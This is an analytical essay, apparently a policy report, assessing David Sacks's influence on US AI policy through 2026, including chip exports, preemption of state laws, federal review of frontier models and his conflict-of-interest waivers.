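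In September 2026 three US security agencies supported Sacks. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) stated that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for R1 and V3, and that the $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of that data. But at least eight of the twelve American models on the agencies' list, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions. The agencies name models and skills in their section on DeepSeek but publish no samples or account records, though they may well have better evidence than they published. An outsider still can't check Sacks's claim about the original R1, but the claim that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale now has strong support.

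Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation. It presents them partly as a way around American chip limits. Distillation makes chip controls less effective, because a company that copies a rival's results needs less computing of its own. But the effort Chinese developers put into it also suggests that the chip shortage is hurting them.

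### Chip exports

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, faced caps, while China and other adversaries remained barred. The administration intended the caps to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in America and allied states.

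Sacks argued that the rule insulted friendly countries and would drive them to Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. Sacks, who was travelling with Trump, defended the decision that day at an investment forum in Riyadh.

Trump announced large AI projects in the Gulf on the same trip. The biggest was a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Sacks helped negotiate these deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each company could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

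Critics feared that the chips would leak to China or that Chinese companies would rent them remotely. Sacks answered in June 2025 that people talked about the chips as if someone could carry them off in a briefcase, when they came in eight-foot, two-ton server racks that he said an inspector could simply count.

This answer works well for a large campus with American partners, where a missing rack would be obvious, but poorly for smaller servers that pass through several resellers, and it doesn't address remote access. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

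Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US limits on sales to China. The administration blocked these sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25%.

Trump made the decisions, and Sacks defended them in public. He argued that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that a ban would give the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could then use the profits to improve its chips and compete abroad. He also argued that if Chinese developers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, they would find it harder to switch away from them.

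The objection to selling chips to China is that the country lacks computing power more than anything else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Each chip sold to China can train models or serve users there, whoever made it. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

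China's behaviour has also undermined the case for selling it Nvidia chips. The government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in December 2025 Sacks himself said China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If the government is set on replacing Nvidia, sales can delay the change but probably can't prevent it, and they would give Chinese labs more computing power in the meantime. Sacks's argument is much stronger for the Gulf states, which have no chip industry of their own to protect.

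The US government still licenses the H200 for China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it there under licence, as Faisal reports. The company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang.

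Congress is moving towards much tighter limits. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal describes three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, address remote access to chips in foreign data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
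- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. Congress has not yet passed the new bills, but leaders of both chambers support them, and Sacks's position on chips for China is losing.

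### Preemption

Sacks wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws so that companies would have "one rulebook". He argued that AI is clearly interstate commerce because a company might develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and serve a customer in a fourth. He also argued that start-ups would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, and that in practice a few large Democratic states would set the standard for everyone.

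The practical argument for a single federal standard is a good one, and many of Sacks's opponents agree that one would be better, but they ask what it would contain. Congress had passed no general AI law, so cancelling the state laws would have left most of the field with no specific rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a moratorium barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Sacks publicly supported the moratorium, but some Republicans quickly objected. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not noticed it when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have opposed the bill. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

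Senators rewrote the moratorium so that it applied to states that took money from a new $500 million fund tied to a federal broadband programme. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it because she thought it still didn't protect children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Its supporters did not have the votes to keep it, but the count exaggerates the opposition because many senators joined the majority only once the moratorium was clearly lost.

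**The executive order.** Republican leaders tried again that autumn to put preemption into the defence bill and failed. Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025, with Sacks beside him. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one puts pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it consults Sacks's office.
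- The Commerce Department publishes a list of state laws it considers too burdensome.
- States with laws on that list can lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies look for other grants to which they can attach similar conditions.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when a state requirement to alter a model's truthful output would amount to forcing a company to deceive its customers.

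The order also directed Sacks and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a federal law. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not fight state laws that protect children. This met one of Blackburn's objections, but the order's exemptions apply only to the proposed law and don't limit what the task force may challenge in court.

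Much of the opposition again came from Trump's own side. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, saw the policy as a favour to technology billionaires at the expense of Trump's voters. These critics care about states' rights, children and the power of large technology companies, and few of them come from the effective altruist groups that Sacks blames for resistance to AI.

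Some parts of the order have a stronger legal basis than others. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states, which makes it harder to argue that a state AI law is invalid just because it affects companies elsewhere. Free speech claims look more promising where a state dictates what a developer must publish. The threat to grants is also legally vulnerable, since Congress normally sets the conditions on federal money. A preemption statute would avoid most of these problems, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026.

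The proposed bills have changed considerably since the moratorium. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

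In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported late that month that Congress looked unlikely to act before the midterm elections.

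Sacks succeeded in making preemption a normal part of federal AI bills, but it now comes with greater concessions. The 2025 moratorium imposed no requirements on AI companies, while the Senate negotiators would pair preemption with a power to block models, which is close to the "DMV for AI" that Sacks warns against.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump ordered in January 2025 appeared on 23 July as *Winning the Race*. Sacks signed it with Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Dean Ball, then at the White House science office, was the main staff drafter, and Krishnan played a central role. The drafters also had more than 10,000 public comments to consider. The plan is therefore better evidence of what the administration could agree on than of Sacks's personal views.

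The plan's 90 or so recommendations cover innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Many closely follow Sacks's positions. The plan supports open models, faster permits for data centres and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. It also advises against sending federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules, an idea repeated in the December order.

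Other parts of the plan take dangerous uses of AI more seriously than Sacks's attacks on "doomers" might suggest. It calls for research into how models work and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. It also suggests using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require.

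### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

Trump signed the order against "woke AI" on the same day. Sacks had complained about political bias in models since Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate images, and the order cites that case without naming Google. Sacks described his part in the order on X, writing that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he said there was only one person to call, the conservative activist Christopher Rufo.

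The order sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", meaning it answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour.

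In December 2025, the White House budget office explained how agencies should apply this. Agencies write the two principles into contracts and ask the seller for basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and for a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases, they may also ask about the instructions given to the model and the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no minimum score for models. If a seller breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

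In practice, this is mostly a mild disclosure rule. The neutrality test is harder to defend because officials have to decide which judgements are ideological, and the order already labels one kind as ideological. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that sells one model to everyone has a reason to keep the changes it makes for the government in the public version.

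## Access to the president, money and influence

Sacks partly credited the podcast for his government job. He said in July 2025 that he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on *All-In* (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*).

Once Sacks was in the White House, his co-hosts gained access too. In March 2025 Friedberg and Palihapitiya recorded outside the East Wing and interviewed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Days later they spent nearly two hours with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and in September the show posted a private tour of the Oval Office with Trump. The New York Times (2025) described these visits in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a long investigation of Sacks. Cabinet secretaries often give interviews to shows with large audiences, but it is unusual for a host to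 be working for the president at the time.

### "Winning the AI Race"

The US government launched the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at "Winning the AI Race", an event that was partly a live podcast. *All-In* hosted it with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors. Several hundred people attended the event at the Andrew Mellon Auditorium, a few blocks from the White House. Sacks shared the stage with his co-hosts and three founders of the forum, one of whom, Jacob Helberg, was Trump's nominee for a senior post at the State Department.

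The guests included Vance, Kratsios, Huang and Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD. Friedberg said AI was "not destroying jobs" and accused the media of creating a false narrative. Vance told the audience, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Trump then spoke for nearly an hour. He signed three orders, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems and "woke AI", and gave the pen to Sacks.

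Sacks had first planned for *All-In* to host the event alone. In a written proposal seen by The New York Times, the show asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events at a summit "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". Two people with knowledge of the episode told the paper that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worried that the event would look like an official endorsement of *All-In* and asked for a co-host. Sacks then approached Hill and Valley.

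Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the event, and the organisers would not say how much the two companies paid. The show had offered a V.I.P. reception for sale, but Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that "no V.I.P. reception occurred" and that *All-In* lost money on the event. Her answer does not establish what the sponsors received.

An event that loses money can still be good publicity. The New York Times estimated that ticket sales for the All-In Summit rose by about $6 million in 2025, to $21 million. The show was already growing, so Sacks's job can't explain the whole increase. Hoffman said Sacks had given up the show's AI and crypto revenue, such as sponsorships, but could still share in ticket and tequila sales.

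The proposal is better evidence than most of what critics say about *All-In*, because it is a document and does not depend on memory. It shows that *All-In* tried to charge for a place near the president at an event that one of the show's owners was organising as a government official. Wiles's reported solution dealt with the branding but did less about access, since the new co-host also represented technology investors.

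### Trump's call to the 2026 summit

On 14 September 2026, Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. He said of the recent warnings about catastrophe, "The whole thing is a hoax." The crowd gave Trump a raucous reception, according to Basu.

Huang was more careful when he spoke for himself. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, for "great courage" and said people should take whistleblowers seriously. The hosts had been less sympathetic to Coxon's warning in their previous episode. Huang rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but he also thought that an AI company should slow down or pause if it believed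 it was losing control, which is close to Sacks's advice to worried labs. Nvidia sells chips to most of those labs, so it would lose sales in a general slowdown.

The call was excellent publicity for the summit, but it is weak evidence that the podcast changed Trump's mind. He had called Huang, and he had long disliked AI regulation. In a Truth Social post that month, he repeated the word "hoax", refused to allow a slowdown and promised to create an "AI Force", according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

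### Sacks's investments and ethics waivers

A federal criminal law bars officials from working on government matters that affect their own finances. The law makes an exception for officials who disclose an interest and receive a waiver, which must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee to the government's ethics office identified this exception as the legal basis for Sacks's crypto waiver.

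The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed that waiver on 5 March 2025. It allowed Sacks to work on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever, an investigative news site. In ethics law, this phrase covers measures that affect a whole industry, such as a rule for every crypto exchange, but not a contract or lawsuit involving one named company. Sacks received a second waiver for AI.

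Sacks first had to sell many of his investments. Fortune (2025) reported that he and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. They were also selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House said he had sold or begun selling "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest.

That percentage depends on which companies count. The New York Times found in Sacks's disclosures that he had kept 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, and that at least 449 of them were in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver labelled only 11 of the 449 as AI interests. The filings classified the other 438 as software or hardware, although these companies advertised AI products or services, and 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names. Palantir, for example, appeared as "software as a service", while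 its website offered "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision".

The waiver said that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", though many probably would. This is a fair point about some of them, because by 2025 almost any software company would mention AI on its website, but it is harder to accept for CrewAI, which has AI in its name. In the count of 449, a tiny stake also carries the same weight as a large one. The public filings do not disclose what the remaining stakes are worth or when Sacks sold the others, so an outsider can't work out how much money he stood to make, or whether he made any.

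Craft owned 7.8% of the crypto company BitGo, a stake that would be worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies that aim to keep a constant price), and BitGo then advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Hoffman replied that the law had "no specific benefit for BitGo". Both statements can be true, because a law that helps a whole industry can still be worth a lot to one investor in it.

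Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", as Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported. She said they lacked the objective analysis that would protect the public. Sacks answered on *All-In* that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's investments. Trump had fired the head of that office a month before the first waiver.

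Sacks hired the defamation law firm Clare Locke while The New York Times was still reporting its story. He later accused the newspaper of stringing together "a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline", according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). The newspaper said it remained confident in its work.

Shontell (2025), the editor-in-chief of Fortune, defended the arrangement in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* She argued that the country needs people who understand AI to shape its AI policy, that such people usually have money in the industry, and that someone worth about $2 billion is unlikely to have gone to Washington to get richer. Sacks told her that think-tank intellectuals "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works". The government does need expertise, but Sacks could have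 offered his while holding his stakes in a blind trust or selling more of them, though those terms might have made him turn down the job. He had asked to continue at Craft, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that his temporary status let the firm keep paying him.

These findings show that Sacks had a financial incentive, since he held stakes in hundreds of technology companies and helped write policies that would make many of them more valuable. They don't establish that the incentive motivated him, because he already opposed AI regulation on the podcast in 2023, before he held any office. But he was already a technology investor then, so his beliefs and his investments both favored light regulation throughout, and his support for it doesn't show which mattered more.

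The case against Sacks is harder to make for the export deals. The New York Times argued that wider sales of Nvidia chips would expand the AI industry and so help his portfolio, while Hoffman said none of his holdings benefited from the Emirati deal. With chips in short supply, sending 500,000 of them abroad could even have raised costs for American start-ups like those Craft owns.

### Mythos and the 90-day review

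Sacks's best-documented intervention came two months after he left the White House. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials worried about banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure and spent weeks drafting an executive order on advanced models. Under the draft, developers could volunteer to give national security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before its release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

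Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026, with technology executives beside him. Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. According to press reports collected in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), he began to raise concerns the night before the ceremony and phoned Trump in the morning, which surprised White House staff. Sacks warned that the review would slow American companies in the race with China, and that a later government could make it compulsory. Trump called off the signing within hours. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead.

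Accounts differ on who else persuaded Trump. The Washington Post reported calls from Musk and from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied this, saying he spoke to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor reported that others in the government also opposed the order, including officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that Sacks "hated it" but that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks may only have reinforced a view Trump already held.

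The delay lasted 12 days. On 2 June Trump signed an order that allowed up to 30 days of voluntary review, Fortune (2026) reported. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The abandoned draft was also voluntary and explicitly stated that it created no licence requirement, so the clearest change was the length of the review, which technology companies had wanted to cut to 14 days.

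Sacks got the review shortened but not removed. His fear that a future president could make the scheme compulsory applies to a 30-day review as much as to a 90-day one. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the result as a move towards oversight, which is reasonable because the administration had begun by repealing Biden's testing rules.

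On *All-In* that May, Sacks accepted that the concern about Mythos was legitimate and that the country needed defences. But he said approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. His description of Anthropic was accurate, but a review matters most when a company does not hold back, and other developers may not be as careful.

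The White House was already restricting Mythos without a formal scheme. Kahn cites reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, while OpenAI faced less scrutiny even though its GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. With a published procedure, the White House might have treated the two companies alike.

### The Fable ban

In June 2026 the administration used a much stronger tool against Anthropic, an export control directive. The dispute led to the suspension of two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June to try to end the suspension, while more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for its reversal.

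The negotiations seem to have depended partly on personalities. *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wired report that talks improved after Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, took over from Amodei. An anonymous participant said Brown was "not being a weirdo like Dario". By November Anthropic was offering a newer model, Fable 5.2, for general use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

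Sacks had been attacking Anthropic since the previous autumn, but that is poor evidence that he had any part in the directive. The directive also fits badly with his stated principles. Only weeks earlier, he had told Trump that even voluntary testing might turn into a licensing system, and a government order that takes a model out of use goes well beyond that. An administration that listened only to *All-In* on regulation would probably not have issued it.

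### Advisers and campaign money

Two of the podcast's four regular hosts, Sacks and Friedberg, sit on PCAST, the president's council of science advisers, along with Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The council can only recommend policies, and Friedberg's work in agricultural science would make him a plausible member without the podcast. Sacks's direct access to Trump has probably mattered more, since he used that rather than the council to stop the May signing.

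Other people connected to the show have brought ideas to the White House. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in for an absent host, helped to devise Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

White House spokesman Kush Desai, however, told Basu that Trump hears from many experts with different views, and that his open line to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead. The dispute over Mythos partly supports this account. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had publicly suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Bessent led much of the response to the model. Trump had heard from both sides. But officials had worked on the draft for weeks, and a former adviser who had the president's phone number was still able to reopen it on the morning of the signing.

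The hosts' allies also tried to influence who sits in Congress, through a midterm operation of more than $100 million that Sacks endorsed and that was meant to advance Trump's AI agenda. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, which was a setback for that agenda. But voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, so the result doesn't show that the money was wasted in the races where the group spent it.

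### Clayton, guardrails and public opinion

When Trump said in September that he would appoint a new AI czar, Palihapitiya was among the people mentioned for the job. On 4 October Trump instead chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name follows Trump's order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task force must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026).

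Trump's choice of an intelligence chief over a podcast host suggests that he had come to see AI more as a security matter. The choice was not a break with Sacks, who is to advise the task force from outside government. The task force's charter calls for plans against threats from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", wording that would fit an episode of *All-In*. Clayton also rejected Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown.

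The task force has no budget or legal authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The week before, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk had joined Trump in signing a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timeline. Vance said at the accord's launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

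Trump's statements on AI regulation varied that autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if by guardrails he means voluntary measures like the June review and the accord.

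Most voters seem to want more than that. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. In May, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, and people can favour a rule without voting on it. But more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter in May asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release. Much of the president's party disagrees with Sacks on this issue, though the president listens to him.
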